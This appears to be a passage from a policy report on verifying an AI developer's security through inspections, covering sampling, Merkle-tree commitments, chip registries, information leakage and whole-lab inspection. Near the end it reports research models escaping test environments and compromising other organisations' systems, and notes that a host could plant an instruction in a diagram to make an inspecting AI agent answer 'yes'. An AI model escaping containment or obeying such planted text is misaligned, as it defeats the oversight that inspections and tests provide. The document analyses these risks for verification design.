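Reusing the same sample limits exposure most and lets inspectors see how particular machines change over time. But after the first visit Larch would know which 20 machines to look after, and if it meant to cheat, it could safely neglect the other 180. A compromise would be to keep 15 machines from visit to visit and draw another five at random from the rest each time. After ten visits the inspectors would have seen about 59 machines. At each visit, they would have only about a 3% chance of finding a fault on a given machine outside the permanent group.

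If a program checks a machine and reports only pass or fail, inspectors can learn whether the machine matches the approved configuration without learning what that configuration is. The chance of detection is the same as with a human check if the program is as thorough as a person, but the program will miss anything odd that it was not written to look for.

If a check reveals so little, there is no reason to stop at 20 machines. The agreed checking program could read the records of all 200, and the inspectors could test whether those records are accurate by opening perhaps five randomly drawn machines at each visit and comparing each one with its record. Similarly, IAEA inspectors spread a sample over two or three methods and use the most precise one on as few items as possible.

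This is probably the best use of random selective access at Larch. The program would find even a single fault if it appeared in the records. To hide a fault, Larch would have to falsify a record, and each visit would have a 2.5% chance of exposing the falsification. That chance is low, but a false record is much harder to explain than a missed update, so the penalty could be much heavier.

### A list that is also a map

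Inspectors need a complete list of machines to draw a fair sample, but an attacker could use a list of Larch's 200 machines, with their locations and software, to choose which to attack first.

North Korea, the main example in the escrow paper by Philippe and colleagues, would probably have to declare 100 to 200 sites, and that declaration would become a list of targets if disarmament talks collapsed.

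Larch could treat its machines like its approvers, with random numbers from 1 to 200 as labels, new ones for every inspection, and a commitment to the list before the draw. The inspectors would then ask for machine 37 without knowing where or what it was. A Merkle tree, the structure that Philippe and colleagues use, lets it commit to the whole list with one short string and later reveal single entries:

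1. Larch writes a record for each machine, with its number, serial number, location and configuration. It adds a different secret random number to each record and hashes the result.
2. It adds 56 dummy entries to bring the total to 256, which makes the pairing come out evenly.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 128. It repeats this until, after eight rounds, only one hash remains.
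4. It sends that final hash to the inspectors before the draw.
5. When they draw number 37, Larch shows them that record, its secret number and the eight other hashes needed to recalculate the final one.
6. The inspectors do the calculation. If their answer matches the hash they already hold, machine 37 was on the list in exactly that form.

The inspectors learn nothing about the contents of the other records. After a draw of 20, the remaining 180 stay secret.

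Larch could still commit to a false list. It could enter one well-kept machine under two numbers and leave out a neglected one, so the checking program should confirm that the list contains 200 different serial numbers. Inspectors also need to know that the machine in front of them is the one in the record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically.

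The warhead-tracking system in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* would make it harder to invent a false history for a warhead. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments that gets a new entry whenever the warhead moves or changes status. Each new entry comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the change complies with the treaty, and the other side can periodically ask to open selected entries. The system combines American and Russian hash functions, so neither government has to rely on the other's. A research team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

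Larch's machines could have similar passports, covering installation, repairs and disposal. But the system depends on accurate underlying records. Its designers expect states to keep these accurate because an error could make them lose track of a nuclear weapon. That reasoning is weaker for Larch, which could leave one server off its inventory without much danger to itself.

### Drawing from somebody else's list

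A sample drawn from Larch's list cannot include a machine that Larch left off it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing as separate tasks.

The inspectors therefore need some information that does not come from Larch. A single clue helps if the committed list is organised by location. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points over a map of North Korea and give each point its own entry in the tree, whether or not there is a site there. Opening one entry then shows whether the state declared anything at that point. Larch could build its tree from rack positions in the same way, but the inspectors would still miss any omission that nobody saw.

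Tracking chip sales could provide a more systematic count. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory that would follow each AI chip from the factory to its owner. At the time, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips, so governments could plausibly monitor them all. Inspectors would choose chips at random from the directory, and their owners would have to produce them.

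Shavit proposed a way to catch secret training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips. Shavit calculated that if the world had 10 million chips, inspectors would need to sample about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

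The method is practical because a large training run uses many chips and leaves evidence in many places. The required sample grows quickly as runs get smaller. To catch one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, inspectors would have to check about 24,300 chips a year from an owner with 100,000. Shavit's plan deliberately leaves out the spread of finished models.

Later proposals keep the directory but change how inspectors reach the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a registry of advanced chips, followed by random audits. Belfield also discusses sending cryptographic challenges to random chips, so that an auditor could learn whether a chip was in use but nothing about its work.

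Avellar and Grunewald propose that American export officials pick chips at random by serial number and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send them in, for instance to a US embassy. The officials would never enter the data centre. The burden on owners should be small, since data centres already remove failed chips. In one group of 1,056 chips, about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

Such a request would show that Larch still had a particular chip. Inspectors would learn little about the machine's configuration, because unplugging a chip and posting it to an embassy separates it from most of the software and settings they want to check. They would still need to visit the data centre to check those. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

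No independent directory exists yet, and outside estimates are incomplete. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Inspectors using such data might know roughly how many chips Larch had bought without knowing how many were at each of its three sites.

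Electricity meters would give another rough count. If all of Larch's machines used similar amounts of power, one extra machine would raise the total by 0.5%, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. A chip directory would be more precise, but it would cover only AI chips. An ordinary file server can store a copy of the weights without any AI chips, so it would not appear in the directory, and Larch could also leave it off the list.

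## What inspectors can still infer, and whether it matters

Inspectors searching for an unlisted file server would pass through much of Larch. They would notice the make of the machines, the number of guards on duty and how long staff took to find a record. These details are collateral information, which means information beyond the facts the inspectors came to check. One such detail is usually harmless, but several together can reveal something that Larch never showed anyone.

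### How harmless details combine

*PrivacyPeek* (2026), a study of what AI agents look up while they work, gives the example of a shop's customer-service agent that has to report a customer's loyalty points and the overall status of their deliveries. The agent also opens the customer's individual purchases and recent address changes, which it does not need. From these it can work out that the customer is probably pregnant and may be about to move, although no record mentions a pregnancy.

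Something similar could happen at Larch. Suppose a software supplier publishes a security update on the first of the month, and the approved configuration immediately requires it. On the eighth, Larch fails the configuration check it passed a month earlier. The checking program reports only a single word, but a rival who reads the supplier's announcement can make a good guess at which flaw Larch hasn't fixed. Larch would be safer if the program withheld the result until Larch had time to install the update.

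The pace of computing jobs can also reveal a laboratory's research strategy, even when all its data is sealed, according to *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Larch's hashes avoid this problem because they go out every hour, whatever the staff are doing.

Bargaining over access can also reveal what a host wants to protect. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) deals with automated negotiators in fields such as insurance. An opponent can infer their hidden limits from the size and timing of their concessions, even when cryptography protects those limits. Similarly, if a host opens nine rooms immediately but argues for an hour about the tenth, inspectors can guess that the tenth is sensitive. The paper proposes making the negotiator's behaviour partly random. Larch could also close a few ordinary rooms, or agree on the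 route months ahead so that nobody has to bargain on the day.

Several of the procedures designed for Larch would leave traces of this kind:

| What inspectors observe | What they could add to it | What they might work out | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved chips and software | The same products, bought at home | Flaws that Larch shares | Larch's own experts attack the same products first |
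| Monthly totals of outgoing data | Job adverts and published research | When a large project began or ended | Report only whether the total is under the cap |
| How fast Larch answers requests | Visits at different hours | When few staff are on duty | The same fixed delay for every answer |
| Guards and cameras along the route | Building plans from a public archive | Gaps in the patrols | A separate entrance for inspectors |

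The checking program's answers are a small part of the problem, and simple arithmetic shows how small. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so monthly checks of Larch's five claims produce at most 60 bits a year. If Larch passes each check with probability p, independently of the others, an answer carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a pass rate of 95%, that is about 0.29 bits an answer, or 17 bits a year. A single photograph of a server room can contain millions. Seventeen bits could still do damage if a spy chose the questions, but with fixed questions they mostly tell the rival how often Larch complied.

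### Why reassurance exposes weakness

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. Daley (2026) summarises their argument in *Proving the Negative*. A state needs to see that its rival is complying, but the access that would reassure it can also reveal weaknesses in the rival that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. If no level of access is both informative enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they cannot make a deal, even if both would prefer one.

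The conflict is worst when a state cannot check compliance from outside and inspectors must enter sites where banned and permitted work happen side by side. Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many unrelated trade secrets. An AI data centre falls somewhere between the two. It is easy to find, but the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day.

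Agreements with independent inspection have become rare. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new ones in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. This decline fits Coe and Vaynman's argument only loosely. Inspections also exposed weaknesses in the 1990s, so the trade-off alone cannot explain the decline, and changes in politics must also have contributed.

Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examined. They deliberately assume hard conditions, including that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work in detail. Larch is an awkward case even by that standard, because its inspectors would be there to examine its security, whereas an inspector counting missiles might notice a weak fence only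 by accident.

### Separating the answer from everything else

Daley agrees that better analysis should reduce the access a government needs, because it can learn more from less data, but argues that the same analysis can also reveal information unrelated to compliance. Software that can spot a forbidden training run in compliance data can also estimate how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Combined with satellite images and data on electricity use and hiring, even a narrow report could help show when the next model is due.

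Daley, who is chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks this can start a feedback loop:

1. The host fears what a rival could infer, so it provides less data.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the host is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof.
4. Meeting the stricter standard takes more access, which makes the host more afraid.

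The nuclear test ban talks of early 1963 show how political the standard of proof can be. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

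As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. The system should use technical means and institutional procedures to separate the compliance answer from everything else, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Before anyone relies on the system, experts should test how much information it leaks when somebody asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data.

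There is little evidence that this is possible. Daley points to recent work on "minimal disclosure", which offers a way to measure and reduce leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that it had let outside bodies, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test one of its smaller Gemini models on confidential questions inside what it calls a cryptographic "box". The aim was to get the scores without revealing the questions to the company, which could use them to prepare later models. The test is evidence that two parties can compute an answer from secrets they want to protect. But everyone involved wanted it to work, and none of them had a government's resources to attack the box.

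*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, assumes much less trust. Network taps would collect evidence from the host's servers, and an isolated auditing environment would analyse it and disclose only limited information. The design uses repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring instead of relying on chips that both sides trust. It is still a design, whereas Google DeepMind's test involved a real model.

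Leak tests have the same limit as red-teaming. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* explains that an attack can disprove a privacy guarantee by succeeding, but its failure doesn't prove the guarantee holds. The paper also warns that remote attestation shows that a particular program ran, but not that the program released only what it should.

Some of Larch's claims would come close to meeting Daley's requirement. A zero-knowledge proof that a list has no more than 40 names reveals nothing else about the list. Checking the cap on outgoing data could produce one answer a month. The requirement can't be met when inspectors have to look for something Larch has not declared, because a search isn't limited to a fixed question. An inspector looking for a 201st machine has to look in places that turn out to hold other things, and will see those too.

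### Rules on records and reports

Where machines cannot separate relevant material from irrelevant material, the host has to rely on rules. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to ignore or discard irrelevant material, and limits their final report to information directly related to the treaty.

A separate Confidentiality Annex, in the treaty text published by the OPCW, covers what happens to the information afterwards:

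- The host can designate any information it supplies as confidential.
- Staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work.
- Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one site may stay there under lock and key.
- The secretariat should, as far as it can, store information in a form that does not directly identify the site.
- Inspectors may not pass what they learn to any unauthorised person, even after they leave the job.
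- They sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards.

These rules make sense for a chemical plant, but at Larch the limits on notes and reports have the same weakness as the shrouding rules, because they cover only information unrelated to the inspection. An inspector could write down where the key server is, keep the note and include it in the report without breaking any rule about relevance. An AI agreement would need to limit what inspectors record about the controls to the agreed answer and the steps that produced it.

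Another problem is that the accusing state sees the inspectors' preliminary report before the host can comment on it. Inspectors must send this report to the OPCW's Director-General within 72 hours of returning to their office, and the Director-General promptly passes it to the accusing state, the host and the Executive Council. Inspectors must leave out irrelevant facts and, if necessary, put sensitive ones in a safer form, but the host reviews only the draft final report, which can take 20 days to arrive. If the preliminary report mentioned an unfixed security flaw at Larch, the accusing state could have more than two weeks to exploit it before the host's review began.

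The OPCW's penalties for leaks are mild. Its Director-General must investigate alleged breaches, can discipline staff and, in serious cases, can waive their immunity from prosecution. The OPCW itself is not liable for anything its staff reveal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues adds criminal penalties for staff, but these do little to protect the host because the same draft entitles both governments to all the inspection results.

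### The observer's telephone

The accusing state's observer is the largest gap in the chemical rules. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the observer call the state's embassy throughout the inspection and requires the host to provide the means of communication. The inspectors share their findings with the observer as they go, so the accusing government could learn of a discovery within hours.

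The Confidentiality Annex does not mention observers. Its secrecy agreements cover the OPCW's own staff, but an observer works for a government. One paragraph requires states to respect the confidentiality of information they receive from the OPCW, which probably covers what the inspectors tell the observer. It is much less clear whether that paragraph covers what the observer sees firsthand. The annex provides no penalty for a government that quietly uses the information.

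The host could keep the observer away from the site, but British hosts who tried that in an exercise faced a hostile press conference. Larch's government could instead negotiate different rights for observers. An observer could watch the two sides draw the random numbers, check the seals and see the lights on the checking computer. That is enough to confirm the inspection was fair. Calls to the embassy during the visit could be limited to complaints about procedure. The inspectors would pass on their findings only after Larch's deadline for repairs.

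This would mean that the accusing state's experts in the capital could no longer suggest a new question within the hour, and that the state would have to wait for news of a fault. That is probably a reasonable trade, given how much a live telephone line could harm a developer.

### Memory, and machines that find flaws

A ban on notes can't stop inspectors from remembering what they see, but it still helps because some things are hard to remember. An inspector who walked past the key server will probably remember the room a year later, but will not remember a configuration file with 3,000 settings. Larch should therefore be strictest about documents and images, and should keep inspectors away from anything simple enough to remember, such as a name on a door.

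Some of what inspectors remember also goes out of date faster than the rest. Larch may replace its software within weeks, but it will keep many of its staff for years and its buildings for decades. A five-year secrecy agreement would last until most of the technical details were obsolete, but the floor plan would still be accurate when the agreement expired.

Daley adds that the host has to consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future tools. In 2030, an AI system may be able to infer a great deal from a log that an analyst in 2026 can't interpret. The ban on keeping records is therefore more valuable than it looks, because this analysis is only possible if someone has kept the log.

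AI systems can already break into real organisations. *Who checks what AI can do?*, a commentary by Holz in *Science*, recounts how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The companies disclosed this voluntarily, and Holz points out that nobody outside them could have discovered or reproduced what happened. The incidents therefore provide little evidence of how much a small clue from an inspection would help such a model.

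A clue would probably help an attacker most if it let them build a copy of the system. Suppose an inspector remembers only the name and version of the software on Larch's gateway. A rival could install the same software on its own computers and have thousands of AI agents attack it for months without setting off any alarms at Larch. Before such agents existed, this would have needed a large team of scarce experts.

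Larch can use the same tools, though, and it knows its own systems completely. If its agents find the flaw first, what the inspector remembers is of little use, provided Larch can fix the flaw quickly. It can update some software in an afternoon, but a flawed chip may take years to replace. Larch therefore has more reason to worry about what inspectors learn of its hardware than about its software version.

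One appealing alternative is an AI inspector whose memory the two sides can erase. Bottazzi and Park (2026) study a commercial version, called an NDAI zone, in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. Agents for an inventor and an investor negotiate inside a protected area of a chip, and if they reach no deal, the system deletes everything the inventor's agent disclosed. At Larch, an agent could read the complete network diagram, search it for routes around the gateway, report only whether it found one, and then be erased.

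That would largely solve the problem of the undeclared machine, because a flexible agent can follow up an oddity that a fixed program would miss. But Bottazzi and Park note that such agents have no built-in way to tell a secure environment from an insecure one, and must rely on whatever evidence somebody gives them. An agent could therefore disclose Larch's secrets in an environment that only appeared secure. The inspectors would also worry that Larch had hidden an instruction in the diagram telling the agent to answer "yes".

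### Whole-lab inspection

Some people think it is a mistake to hide so much from inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection" for the United States and China to enforce a slowdown in AI development. Each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. They would see about as much as a company's chief information security officer.

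The case for it rests on four premises:

1. AI companies already monitor themselves so closely, in many cases recording screens and keystrokes, that inspectors would mostly need permission to read existing records.
2. Both countries would suffer from reckless AI development anywhere, so both have a reason to accept inspectors.
3. Chip production is concentrated enough for governments to notice large projects outside the inspected companies.
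4. Rival states can steal the companies' secrets anyway, so showing them to inspectors changes little.

The proposal has advantages over managed access. It needs no new technology, whereas many of the tests for Larch depend on equipment that nobody has tried against a state. Inspectors who can read staff messages might find an employee joking about a server that is not on the list, or see that a colleague has coached an approver for an interview. They might also catch two approvers copying the weights on government orders, which the narrower procedures probably wouldn't reveal.

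But the fourth premise is much weaker for model weights than for ideas. AI Frontiers cites employees who change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems. An engineer can take a training method to a new employer without copying a file. Nobody can memorise 2 terabytes of weights, and a developer can limit how fast anyone can transfer them out of the building. The article also mentions bribery, hacking and tampering with hardware, which do threaten weights, but these cost money, take time and sometimes fail.

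The harm from exposing a secret to inspectors depends on how likely the rival already is to steal it. Suppose losing the secret would be a loss of L to Larch's side, the rival has a chance q of stealing it without inspections, and the inspectors are certain to pass it on. The inspections then add an expected loss of (1 − q) × L. That is a tenth of L if q is 90%, but nine tenths of L if Larch improves its security until q is 10%.

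Similarly, a map of Larch's defences can do less harm when theft is already likely. If the chance of theft is 90%, even a perfect map can raise it by only 10 percentage points. A map that raised the chance from 10% to 40% would add 30 points and so do three times as much harm.

This creates a contradiction if governments use whole-lab inspection to verify security. Its supporters can say that exposure does little harm because the developer's defences are poor, but then inspectors should conclude that the defences are poor. If Larch's five claims are true and its protection is strong, the main reason for not worrying about exposure no longer applies, so inspections would do a developer the most harm when its security was strongest.

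Supporters could answer that no developer will get q anywhere near 10%. According to AI Frontiers, protection against states will probably remain enormously difficult even after companies fix the obvious weaknesses, and some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 were just as pessimistic. If they are right, broad inspections would give a rival superpower little it could not already get. However, an agreement to secure weights is also meant to stop criminals and smaller states, whose chance of success is lower. Every inspector's account and every copy of an internal diagram would give them something new to steal. Brundage and colleagues warn that deeper access for auditors could expose a company to leaks, theft or sabotage, and recommend that auditors work in secure environments when they need access to valuable assets.

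AI Frontiers cites the precedent of Russian and American inspectors who visited each other's bases and counted warheads. This precedent supports the proposal less than it seems to, because the warheads stayed under covers, and the two governments accepted the visits partly for that reason.

### What a walk through the building gives away

Letting inspectors into a data centre is easier to justify than letting them read everything a developer writes down. Rows of servers look much alike, most of the chips are commercial products, and inspectors can't see a model's weights by looking at the machine that holds them. They would learn roughly how much computing power the site has, but a rival can already estimate that from its electricity supply and cooling equipment.

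Harack and colleagues think governments could verify compliance with rules on data centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would put purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and add a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results privately. To make visits less risky, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and from sensitive military sites. An inspector who strayed would then see more AI chips rather than, for example, a missile programme.

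These arguments work well for counting chips but much less well for checking security. Someone who walks through Larch's data centre learns almost nothing about the model, but may learn a lot about how to reach it, such as where the cameras point, which door staff prop open, what type of lock protects the enclave and where the outgoing cables run. They can't see how the software is configured, which matters most for the five claims.

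Governments might still use whole-lab inspection briefly. If Larch's protection is poor when an agreement begins, broad access would do relatively little harm and could help both sides agree on what the company has. Larch could then build its enclave in a new building, with new keys and different cable routes, and admit inspectors there only under the narrower procedures. Replacing its staff would be harder, though, and a rival's inspectors would already know who many of the 40 people with access to the weights were.
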